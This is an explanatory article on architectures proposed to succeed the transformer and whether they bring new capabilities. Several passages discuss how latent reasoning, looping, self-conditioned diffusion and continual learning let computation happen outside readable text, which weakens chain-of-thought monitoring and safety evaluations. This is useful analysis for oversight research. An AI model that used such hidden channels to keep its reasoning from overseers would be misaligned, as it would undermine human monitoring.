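# New architectures after the transformer: whether they would bring new capabilities, whether they would still be called language models, and what they mean for safety evaluations

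## Transformer language models and what a capability barrier would be

The term "large language model" (LLM) usually refers to a large neural network trained mainly to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nearly all LLMs share one basic design, the transformer, introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, found that the largest and most capable models with downloadable weights, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, were still transformers that generate text one piece at a time. Engineers have also released networks that depart from this design, and leading researchers disagree about whether the transformer is a barrier to abilities that another design would bring. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because people use both "architecture" and "barrier" to mean several different things.

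### How a transformer writes

Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer revises every vector. Billions of numbers, called the network's weights, govern these revisions. Developers train the network by feeding it text, comparing its predicted next token with the real one, and adjusting the weights slightly to make the real one more likely.

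Inside a layer, the step that moves information between positions is attention. The layer computes three shorter vectors from each position's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position *i* with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. In the formal model of *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the result is

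$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \tau)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \tau)}$$

where *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values and *τ* is a constant. In words, position *i* receives an average of the values at earlier positions, weighted towards those whose keys match its query. If the text is a program, the position that holds `print(x)` can in this way draw on the line that gave x its value. Each layer runs many such comparisons side by side. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds the results to the vector that came in.

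After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one of the likely tokens. One run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes.

Almost every argument about replacing this design raises two of its consequences. First, as Raschka notes, attention compares every position with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A document twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Second, results move only upwards through the layers within a pass. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that shallower layers cannot use what a deep layer has worked out, so a result from layer 20 cannot serve as the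 starting point for layer 5 at a later position. The number of layers therefore limits how many consecutive steps the model can take in a single pass, however long the problem.

A model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which the next pass reads in at the bottom layer and can build on using every layer. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. People can read it, and developers now train models to produce a great deal of it before they answer. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to jotting down the steps of a hard maths problem and credits it with most of the past two years' advances in reasoning. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), says that chain of thought greatly expands what transformers can express.

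### Four things that reports of a new architecture mix together

Strictly, a network's architecture is the fixed plan of its computation, meaning which layers it has and how they connect. Announcements use the word more loosely, and an improvement that readers credit to a new architecture may come from the training objective, the training procedure, or the software around the finished model.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairly clean test of a change in architecture. It starts from the design of Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaces three quarters of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The rest of the recipe stays close to the original. The paper reports a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of handling long inputs. But that version of the hybrid also used a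 newer method of adapting to long inputs, so the architecture was not the only difference. When both models used the older method, the gap was 6.0 points.

The training objective is what a model is trained to do. LLaDA, a text diffusion model, is trained to restore randomly masked tokens, and it writes by filling in a whole passage over several steps. Raschka explains that its network is still an ordinary transformer, the same as Llama 3's but without the attention mask that hides later positions from earlier ones.

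The training procedure may change while the training goal stays the same. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a very small network, drew attention for solving visual puzzles with a "hierarchical" design. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, approximately reproduced its scores, including 32% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-1, and then removed parts to see which mattered. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the hierarchical design made minimal difference compared with a transformer of similar size. Much of the performance came from an outer loop in which the network repeatedly refined its answer, and this loop mattered most during training.

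The harness is the software that feeds a model its task, memory and tools during a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, under a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes of its choosing. The same network scored 99.9% under a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. News reports then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored under the standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW acknowledged that its own coverage had made this comparison without noting that the harnesses differed. TNW also reported that Astra with its reasoning setting at "none" still scored 96.7% under the second harness, 34 points above its best result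 under the first.

The effects of design and training are harder to separate in a commercial system such as Astra. Hashim relays an anonymous source's report that the model loops some of its layers, running them several times before each token, which would be a change of design. But OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Without a version of Astra that differs only in the looping, nobody outside the company can tell how much the looping contributed.

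### One task, three kinds of barrier

Suppose a program sets five variables, `a` to `e`, to the numbers 0 to 4, then swaps them in hundreds of lines such as `a, c = c, a`. Researchers call the task of working out the final value of `a` state tracking. Following a shell game is the same problem, and so is working out a chess position from a list of moves written in some notations.

A person would keep a small table and update it at every line. For a transformer that must answer in one forward pass, the direct equivalent is to use one layer per line, but a long program has more lines than the model has layers. A faster method is to combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine the results, and repeat. Ten rounds cover about a thousand lines, and twenty cover about a million. The depth required still grows slowly with the length of the program, while a transformer's depth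 is fixed. Merrill and colleagues set out the formal result that no transformer of fixed depth can track such swaps over programs of every length, assuming that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. Roughly, this assumes that circuits of constant depth cannot do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. This barrier limits what the design can compute, so no setting of the weights would overcome it. The result applies only to a model that writes no reasoning text, and even then a deep enough transformer exists for any one length of program.

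Even when a design has weights that would solve a task, training may not find them with any feasible amount of data. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the shuffling of five variables into Python sessions in which print statements reveal part of the state. They fine-tuned a small pretrained transformer on sessions of 64 commands. Its accuracy fell as the reveals became sparser, from one after every command to one after every four, and it did not learn the task when each command reassigned all five variables. They also trained networks of 280 million parameters from scratch on up to 64 commands. The transformer failed again, while DeltaNet, a recurrent design, learned the task and generalized to longer sessions when given an extended range of memory updates. The theorem concerns programs of every length, so it does not by itself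 explain a failure at 64 commands.

Training data seems to be a large part of the explanation. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found that as sequences get longer and the number of possible states grows, the amount of training data needed for state tracking rises much faster for transformers than for recurrent networks. Their transformers applied little of what they learned at one sequence length to other lengths, and training on one length sometimes hurt performance at another. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), a transformer trained to track rearrangements of three objects fitted its training sequences but failed on new ones. Recurrent networks can also fail to learn what they are able to express. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) reports a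 clear gap between the two in one recurrent family. A proof that an architecture can solve a problem is therefore weak evidence that a trained model will solve it.

The remaining kind of barrier is the amount of computation required. A transformer can write out the value of every variable after every command, which reduces a long computation to a series of easy steps. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested a transformer that its developers had trained to do this. When given the correct command at each step, the model still had the right state 90% of the time after 128 steps. When it also had to copy out the commands itself, it made copying errors, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The written record also gets long, and nearly half of the model's failures on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, came from reaching its limit of 8,000 tokens. With *m* variables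 and *T* commands, the full record takes on the order of *m* × *T* tokens, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of that number. Tracing a program that runs for a million steps would therefore take an infeasible amount of computation, although nothing in the design prevents it.

Test results do not always show which of these barriers a model has met. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on long lists of variable assignments. All did well when each line only set a variable to a new constant. When lines incremented or swapped variables, all fell to chance at some input length between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The cause could be too little depth, too little relevant training, or too little written working for so many updates, and the published scores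 do not show which. They also do not show how the models would perform with a Python interpreter, which would finish the task in well under a second.

### When a capability counts as new

The interpreter matters because people use models with tools and reasoning text, so a limit on one forward pass may not limit what the whole system can do. A useful test should therefore give the old design more compute, tools, and as much reasoning text as it can use. A capability is qualitatively new if the new design succeeds on a class of tasks where the old design stays near failure even with this help. The tester should define the class of tasks and the level that counts as failure beforehand, and should use the same data, objective and harness for both designs.

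Doing the same tasks with less compute is different from gaining a new capability, and the difference in compute can be measured. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the old design's training compute must grow to match the new design's result. Merrill and colleagues report that their hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens and correspondingly less compute, a gain of about two. That saving is useful to a developer, but a transformer can reach the same score with about twice the compute. A new capability would require a factor so large that nobody could supply the compute, or one that kept rising without limit as the tasks got longer.

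*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) offers partial evidence of a capability barrier. Under suitable conditions, networks that reuse their layers kept tracking state on sequences longer than those in training, while larger transformers of fixed depth did not achieve comparable gains. This comparison partly tests whether more compute would close the gap, but it doesn't show what a transformer could do with a code interpreter and room to write out intermediate steps.

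The harness can also make it look as if a model faces a barrier when it doesn't. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels after the company switched to a harness that retained the model's reasoning and condensed long histories. If a new architecture had got past the first level, a tester comparing it with the leaderboard results would have wrongly credited it with a new capability.

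One objection is that the test is too lenient on the transformer, because it hides a real difference between designs when an interpreter tracks the variables instead of the network. The objection has some merit. Tools help less when part of the state is hidden, as when a program branches on a random number or on an outside service's reply, cases that Siems and colleagues single out as typical of real code. And for someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, it matters a great deal whether the model works a problem out in writing or inside a single pass, even if the answers are identical. The lenient test is the right one for judging what AI systems can do, but the limits of the single pass matter for judging what overseers can see.

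Any design that might succeed the transformer raises three questions. Would it bring capabilities that are new in this sense, or provide the old ones more efficiently? Would people still call it a large language model in conversation, in bets about the future of AI and in law? And would the safety evaluations that developers now rely on, many of which depend on a model doing its long reasoning in readable text, still measure what they are supposed to?

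## How the main alternative architectures work

Engineers have altered the transformer in several ways. Recurrent layers change how the network stores earlier text, and loops change how many times it applies each layer. Latent reasoning and text diffusion change what passes from one run of the network to the next. Test-time training lets some of the weights change during use, and world models are trained for a goal other than predicting text. Developers can combine these changes, and most of the resulting networks still contain ordinary transformer layers.

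### Recurrent layers and hybrids

To produce its next token, a transformer needs the keys and values of every earlier token. Serving software stores them in a KV cache, which avoids recomputing them but grows with the text. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the earlier text at all. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size memory, called the state, and updates it at each token. The millionth token therefore takes no more work than the tenth, but the state has to hold everything from the earlier text that the layer will need later.

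Mamba, probably the best-known recurrent design, belongs to a family called state space models. Its update is

$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

Here *x* is one number from the current token's vector, *h* is the state (a short list of numbers), and *y* is the output. *Ā* sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, *B̄* sets how much of the new input it adds, and *C* turns the state into the output. The layer runs this update separately for each number in the vector.

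Earlier state space models used the same *Ā*, *B̄* and *C* at every token, so they could not skip a filler word and hold on to a name. Mamba computes *B*, *C* and a step size, which controls *Ā*, from the current token. Gu and Dao call this selection. In the simplest case it reduces to a gate:

$$g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

The function *σ* maps its input to a value between 0 and 1. When *g* is close to 0, the layer ignores the token, which is useful for filler words such as "um". When *g* is close to 1, the layer clears its state, which is useful where one document ends and another begins. Gu and Dao tested the effect on a task in which the network must copy certain tokens scattered at irregular intervals among irrelevant ones. Replacing a fixed layer with a selective one, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, raised accuracy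 from 18.3% to 97.0%.

Selection made training harder. With fixed constants, the hardware could process a whole sequence at once as a convolution, which applies the same pattern of weights everywhere. This no longer works when the constants vary from token to token, so Gu and Dao used a parallel scan instead. Two updates in a row, *h* → *ah* + *b* and then *h* → *ch* + *d*, amount to one update of the same form, *h* → *cah* + (*cb* + *d*). The hardware can therefore merge neighbouring updates in rounds, as it can with a long list of variable swaps. *Mamba-3* (2026) keeps this basic scheme but refines the update, partly by using complex numbers, which allow the state to rotate as well as fade.

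DeltaNet stores its memory differently, as a matrix *S* that links keys to values. In the simplest version of such a memory, known as linear attention, the layer adds *vkᵀ* to the matrix for each new key and value, and multiplies the matrix by a query to retrieve a value. It only ever adds, so old entries never leave. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, explain that entries start to collide once the text has more tokens than the key has dimensions. The delta rule retrieves whatever the matrix already holds under the new key, removes some of it, and writes a blend of old and new in its place:

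$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

The number *β*, which the layer computes from the token, sets the strength of the edit. If a memory holds only the number 2, stored under the key 1, and the new value for the same key is 5, then *β* = 0.5 gives 2 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, halfway between the two. With *β* = 1 the new value replaces the old one, and with *β* = 0 nothing changes. Linear attention would have added the two values and stored 7.

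The rule is more useful when the memory holds several entries. Suppose it holds 2 under the key (1, 0) and 9 under the key (0, 1). The same edit to the first entry gives 3.5 and leaves the 9 alone, whereas a single forgetting rate for the whole memory would shrink both. Real keys overlap, so each edit also changes other entries somewhat. General forgetting is still useful, for instance when the topic changes, and *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combines the delta rule with Mamba-style forgetting. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Kimi Delta Attention extends this by applying a separate forgetting rate to each dimension of the key, so that some parts of the memory can last much longer than others.

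Each delta edit depends on what earlier edits left in the matrix, so the original training method processed the text one token at a time. Yang and colleagues rewrote the calculation so that the hardware can process a chunk of tokens, usually 64 or 128, in parallel and pass the matrix from one chunk to the next. This let them train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

Purely recurrent models still do worse than transformers on tasks that require looking up details in a long text, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Hybrid models therefore keep some attention layers. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compares ratios from 24 recurrent layers per attention layer down to 3, looking for designs that match a transformer's recall with a much smaller cache. Several released models use ratios near the lower end. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear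 Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full attention layer, and that Kimi Linear's ratio is about three to one. If every attention layer needs the same amount of cache, a model with a three-to-one ratio stores about a quarter of what a transformer of equal depth would, though its cache still grows with the text.

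Some hybrids use sliding-window attention instead of full attention, so it covers only the most recent tokens. The experiments in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) use a window of 2,048 tokens, with five recurrent layers for every windowed one. A fixed window keeps memory use constant however long the text gets. But anything older than the window is stored only in the compressed state, so the model loses exact lookup in distant text, the main reason to keep full attention.

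Sparse attention is a more conservative way to reduce the compute needed for long texts. It stores every token, as a transformer does, but uses only some of them at each step. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduces, a small component called an indexer gives every earlier token a relevance score. The layer then applies normal attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, under 2% of a text of 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek added this to a model it had already trained. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the model's existing attention, and then trained the whole network on a further 944 billion. The indexer still has to scan all the earlier tokens, though each comparison takes little compute. For very long texts, that scan takes up most of the time, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026), which proposes letting a layer reuse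 an earlier layer's selection.

### Looped transformers

Looping targets a different limit, the number of consecutive steps in one forward pass. If a four-layer transformer runs layers 2 and 3 three times, a token's vector passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The pass uses the weights of only four layers, but it takes about as much computation as a pass through an ordinary eight-layer transformer and can carry out an equally long chain of steps. Some designs loop the entire stack, and *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) gives the depth of *L* layers run *U* times as *L* × *U*.

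Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a core of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core starts from random numbers and receives the output of the opening layers on every loop. Without that repeated input, the result would depend only on the starting point, and the loop would not be stable. During training, the researchers drew a random number of loops for each batch, 32 on average, so that the model would work with few loops or many. To save memory, they computed weight adjustments for the core from only the last eight loops.

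A looped model needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is to fix the number of loops in advance. Geiping and colleagues also tried stopping once another loop barely changed the prediction for the next token. They had not trained their model to stop this way, but the number of loops it used varied by subject, with an average of 3.5 more on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

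Other designs learn when to stop. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, gave their Ouro models an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each loop the probability that processing of the token should stop there. The software combines these estimates into the probability of having stopped by that point, and ends the loop once it passes a threshold. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the probability of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The model would stop there if the threshold were 0.5 but continue if it were 0.9. Training tends to push all the probability onto the last loop, because the later loops predict slightly better and so receive more of the training signal, which improves them further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards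 spreading the probability across the loops.

Learned stopping may save less compute than it seems to. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, describe a token for which the gate predicts an average of 3.7 loops out of eight. But 18% of the probability falls on the last loop, so the running total does not reach a 90% threshold until then, and the token uses all eight. One of their models, with 370 million parameters, predicted 3.74 loops per token but ran 7.76. They traced the problem to a training method that scored a blend of all the loops rather than the single loop at which a token would stop. Scoring each loop separately, with a strong penalty on late stopping, cut the average to 2.83. But servers process many texts together, and each batch must wait for its slowest token. Batching 32 texts raised the number of loops to 4.40 and erased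 most of the advantage over a model with no gate. Batching also removed most of the saving from Ouro's gate.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds to the delay before the next token. It also notes that standard software stores separate keys and values for each layer on each loop, so four loops need four times the cache. Geiping and colleagues found that their model could overwrite older entries and store only four loops' worth without scoring lower on a conversation benchmark. Looping does spare the model from writing out its reasoning. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that repeating layers, unlike writing a chain of thought, doesn't lengthen the text the model has to process.

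Looping gives a model more steps of computation but no more room for facts, because its knowledge is in its weights and every loop uses the same ones. Zhu and colleagues estimated that models store about two bits per parameter, with or without loops. At that rate, their model with 2.6 billion parameters could store roughly 650 megabytes of facts. They also found that looping made the model much better at combining facts, which may be because a later loop can use what an earlier one retrieved. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of a novel's author, so the model must retrieve the author first. A standard transformer can do this in one pass only if the birthplace is stored in a layer after the one that retrieves the author. A looped model can retrieve both facts from the same layer, on different loops.

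Looping does not require attention. *CHASE* (2026) also tests looped versions of Mamba-2, which carry a recurrent state from one token to the next and repeat layers at each token.

### Latent reasoning

A looped model does more computation on each token, but at the next position it starts again from the first layer with a newly chosen token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that this token carries at most log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits. For a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that is 16 bits, while the top layer's output is a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. The cache does not make up for this, because shallow layers cannot read what deeper layers have computed. Latent reasoning passes on more information by feeding the vector itself back into the first layer.

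COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought", is an early and influential version. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built it from GPT-2, a small language model, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode. At each latent step, the model runs once, and the software takes the final layer's vector at the last position and feeds it back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. After a set number of steps, a second marker switches the model back to ordinary writing to produce the answer. The layers themselves stay the same.

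No dataset shows what these vectors ought to contain, so Hao and colleagues started from written reasoning and removed it in stages. The model first learned to solve problems with every step written out. Then one or more vectors replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on. Training scored only the remaining text, so the vectors had to help predict that text but did not have to summarise the missing steps. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to text partway through, they found signs that a single vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence would have committed the model to one. A related method, CODI, trains the vectors more directly. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes it as self-distillation, with one model as both teacher and student. The model learns to reason both in text and in vectors,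 and at certain steps training pulls its internal vectors in the second mode towards those in the first.

Training such models is slow because feedback removes the main source of parallelism. When developers train an ordinary transformer, they already know every token in the text, so the hardware can process all the positions together, one layer at a time. With feedback, the input at position 501 includes the top-layer vector from position 500, which does not exist until position 500 has gone through the whole stack. That vector depends in turn on position 499. COCONUT needs *n* + 1 sequential passes to train on a problem with *n* latent steps. This is practical for the handful of steps in its experiments, but feedback at every token of a text with trillions of tokens would be too slow.

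The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues uses feedback at every token and gets around most of this cost. It still picks a token and writes ordinary text. But its next input combines the token's usual vector, *e*, with the previous top-layer vector, *h*:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The two *W* matrices contain learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. In effect, the token sets how much of each part of the previous vector gets through. During text generation, this adds less than 1% to the computation for each token, since the model has already produced the previous vector.

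For training, Wang and colleagues replaced the long chain with a few passes over the whole text. The first pass has no feedback. For the second, they move every top-layer vector from the first pass one position to the right, combine it with the token there, and run all positions together again. A third pass does the same with the results of the second. Position 1 is exact after one pass, position 2 after two, and so on, so an exact result for a thousand tokens would take a thousand passes, but the vectors almost stop changing after about three. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) likewise reports two or three. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fixed tokens in each input help the vectors settle this early, but say the exact reason is unclear.

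Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model mostly on single passes and introduced feedback late. A version trained only on one-pass and two-pass batches became unstable when they ran the feedback for longer than in training. When three-pass batches made up 3% of the mix, the model's predictions remained steady through 30 rounds of feedback. They also warn that training can fail to converge if developers cut the extra passes too far. A later variant, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), sends back the outputs of individual components inside the stack as well as the final vector.

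A standard transformer with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens already performs a chain of about *T* × *L* steps, because each token feeds into the next pass. Wang and colleagues stress that the full-bandwidth version has a chain of the same order. With this feedback, however, the chain no longer has to pass through the tokens, so a long calculation can go on in the vectors while little of it shows in the visible text. The feedback doesn't give the model an overwritable memory like DeltaNet's, because the old keys and values stay in the cache.

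### Text diffusion

A model that writes one token per pass is slow and cannot revise what it has written. Text diffusion models work on a whole passage at once. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) introduced LLaDA, which learns by restoring hidden tokens, anywhere from a few to nearly all of the tokens in a text. LLaDA can use words on both sides of a gap, so it has no built-in preference for working from left to right.

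To write eight tokens in four passes, the software starts with eight blanks. The network predicts all eight tokens at once, and the software keeps the two predictions with the highest confidence and blanks out the other six. *Watermarking Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes this procedure in general form. In the next pass, the network uses the two fixed tokens, perhaps one near the start and one near the end, to predict the rest again. Each pass fixes two more tokens, so the text is complete after four. An ordinary transformer would need eight passes. However, tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together, because the network predicts each one without taking into account which of its other predictions will be kept. In this form of diffusion, as *LLaDA-V* (2025) explains, tokens that have replaced a blank don't change. For long answers, the chat version of LLaDA divides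 the text into blocks and fills them from left to right.

Each step of LLaDA passes only tokens and blanks to the next. The network may assign "Paris" a slightly higher probability than "Lyon" for some position, but if the software blanks that position out again, those probabilities are discarded and the next step computes new ones from the visible words. Every intermediate draft is therefore readable and contains everything the next step receives.

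Google's DiffusionGemma changes this. Its developers did not train it from scratch. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), they started from Gemma 4, an ordinary language model, to save computation at some expense in quality. The result writes block by block, and it can still produce text one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes what passes between its steps. One part is the current draft, which begins as random tokens instead of blanks. The other part is a matrix with one vector for each position:

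$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat{\ell}^{\,t})\, W_E$$

The softmax term contains the network's probability for every token in the vocabulary, after some adjustment, and *W_E* contains each token's vector. Each row of *S* is therefore an average of the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. If the network gives "Paris" 60% and "Lyon" 40%, the draft shows only one of them, but the next step also receives 0.6 times the "Paris" vector plus 0.4 times the "Lyon" vector.

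Researchers call this self-conditioning. *Denoising Hierarchical Representations* (2026) explains that consecutive steps are independent passes without self-conditioning, and that the technique adds no extra steps when the model writes. During training, developers commonly run the network once to get an estimate, then feed that estimate back in for about half of the examples and feed in zeros for the rest. The difference between LLaDA and DiffusionGemma resembles the one between written chain of thought and COCONUT, because DiffusionGemma can carry forward information that its drafts don't show. Its channel is more restricted than COCONUT's, though. COCONUT can send back any vector its top layer can produce, while each vector in DiffusionGemma is a mixture of known tokens, and someone with access to the network can list the probabilities behind it.

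### Designs that keep learning in use

In all the designs so far, training fixes the weights and use leaves them alone. Test-time training changes some of them while the model is working. The idea is closer to recurrent layers than it sounds, because Yang and colleagues show that the delta rule is itself a small act of learning. Treat the matrix *S* as the weights of a tiny model that should output the value *v* when given the key *k*. Its error is

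$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S k - v \rVert^2$$

One step of gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, gives exactly the delta rule. In the one-number example, the memory returns 2, but the text supplies 5. The slope of the error at that point is 2 − 5 = −3. Moving against the slope with a step size of 0.5 raises the stored value by 1.5, to 3.5 as before. Researchers sometimes call such a memory "fast weights", because it changes with every token while the rest of the network stays fixed.

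Test-time training layers replace the matrix with a small neural network. As the model processes a text, it repeatedly adjusts this inner network to reduce an error like the one above. To recall something, it runs the inner network on a query. In a similar amount of space, a network with several layers can store more complicated relationships than a matrix, which can only add and scale what it holds. The aim is a fixed-size memory that loses less of a long text than Mamba's or DeltaNet's.

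Learning then happens at two levels. Before release, developers train the whole system to predict text. This training includes finding good starting weights for the inner network and determining what information it should store. During use, only the inner network changes. Each update requires calculating gradients, which takes more computation than a simple recurrent step. Because each update also depends on the previous ones, implementations typically process tokens in chunks to recover some parallelism, much as Yang and colleagues did for DeltaNet.

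The term also covers a method that changes the training procedure but not the architecture. A developer briefly adjusts an ordinary transformer's weights on the examples that come with a task, then has it answer. In both versions, the software usually restores the original weights when the task is over. If an operator keeps the changes, the system continues to learn from one task to the next, which researchers call continual learning. The model in use then gradually becomes different from the one the developer tested.

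### World models that predict representations

The last alternative changes what the network learns to predict. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that predicting text token by token is a poor basis for planning, and Hao and colleagues cite him for a similar point about written reasoning. In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an abstract description of something instead of the thing itself.

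To train a JEPA model on video, the software hides part of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into a set of vectors, and a second encoder does the same for the hidden part. A third network, the predictor, receives the vectors for the visible part and the location of the gap, and predicts the vectors for the hidden part. Training reduces the distance between the predicted vectors and those from the second encoder. A model that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA model can leave such details out of its vectors.

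This freedom means that both encoders could give the same vector for every clip, in which case the predictor would always be right but the system would have learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, developers commonly make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first and keep training from adjusting the copy directly. Another method is to penalise vectors that vary too little from clip to clip.

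For planning, the predictor also receives a proposed action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and estimates the vectors that would follow. The software tests many sequences of actions with the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the vectors for the goal. The system does not need to generate text, so anyone who wants an explanation has to attach a decoder or a language model. However, the encoders and the predictor are often transformers. JEPA differs from an LLM mainly in its training objective and data, so much of the change is not strictly architectural, despite JEPA's name.

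The table compares the designs by what carries information forward, what training adjusts, and how much of the process a person can read without special tools.

| Design | What carries memory | What training adjusts | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | KV cache and the written text | All weights, to predict the next token | All text that passes between runs, including any chain of thought |
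| Recurrent or hybrid model | Fixed-size state, plus a smaller KV cache in a hybrid | All weights, to predict the next token | The same text, but not the state |
| Sparse attention | Full KV cache, used selectively | All weights, plus an indexer that imitates full attention | The same text, and which earlier tokens the indexer chose |
| Looped transformer | KV cache, plus a vector passed from loop to loop | Shared layers that work for several loop counts, and sometimes an exit gate | The text, but not the work between loops |
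| COCONUT | KV cache, plus vectors fed back as inputs | All weights, to predict the text left after removing written steps | The question, the answer and any steps still in writing |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | KV cache, plus the previous top-layer vector | All weights, over one to three passes | Every token, but not the vector sent along with it |
| LLaDA | The partly filled passage | All weights, to restore hidden tokens | Every draft, which is all that passes between steps |
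| DiffusionGemma | The draft, plus one vector per position | The weights of an existing language model, to refine drafts | Every draft, but not the vectors sent along with it |
| Test-time training | Weights that change during use | Starting weights and the way they update | The text, but not what the changed weights have stored |
| JEPA | Vectors that describe a scene | Encoder and predictor, to match the vectors of hidden parts | Nothing, unless developers add a decoder |

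## What mathematical proofs say each architecture can compute

Expressivity theorems establish which problems a network design can solve with some setting of its weights. Theorists usually prove that a design can solve a problem by choosing the weights by hand and showing that they work, and they prove that it can't by showing that no weights would work. Solving a problem normally means giving the right answer for every input of every length.

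Many of these theorems are about whether a design can solve a shell game in one forward pass over the whole list of swaps, however long the list is. Five cups, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5. The model is given a list of swaps, such as positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, and must output where each cup ends up. After those three swaps, cup A is in position 5. This is the same problem as the earlier one about a program that shuffles five variables.

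### Circuits of constant and logarithmic depth

To prove that a network cannot do something, theorists show that a limited kind of circuit could imitate it. A circuit is a set of connected logic gates that turns input bits into an output bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates on the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps must run in sequence, even with unlimited hardware. The number of gates may grow with the input length *n* like *n*² or *n*³, but not like 2ⁿ.

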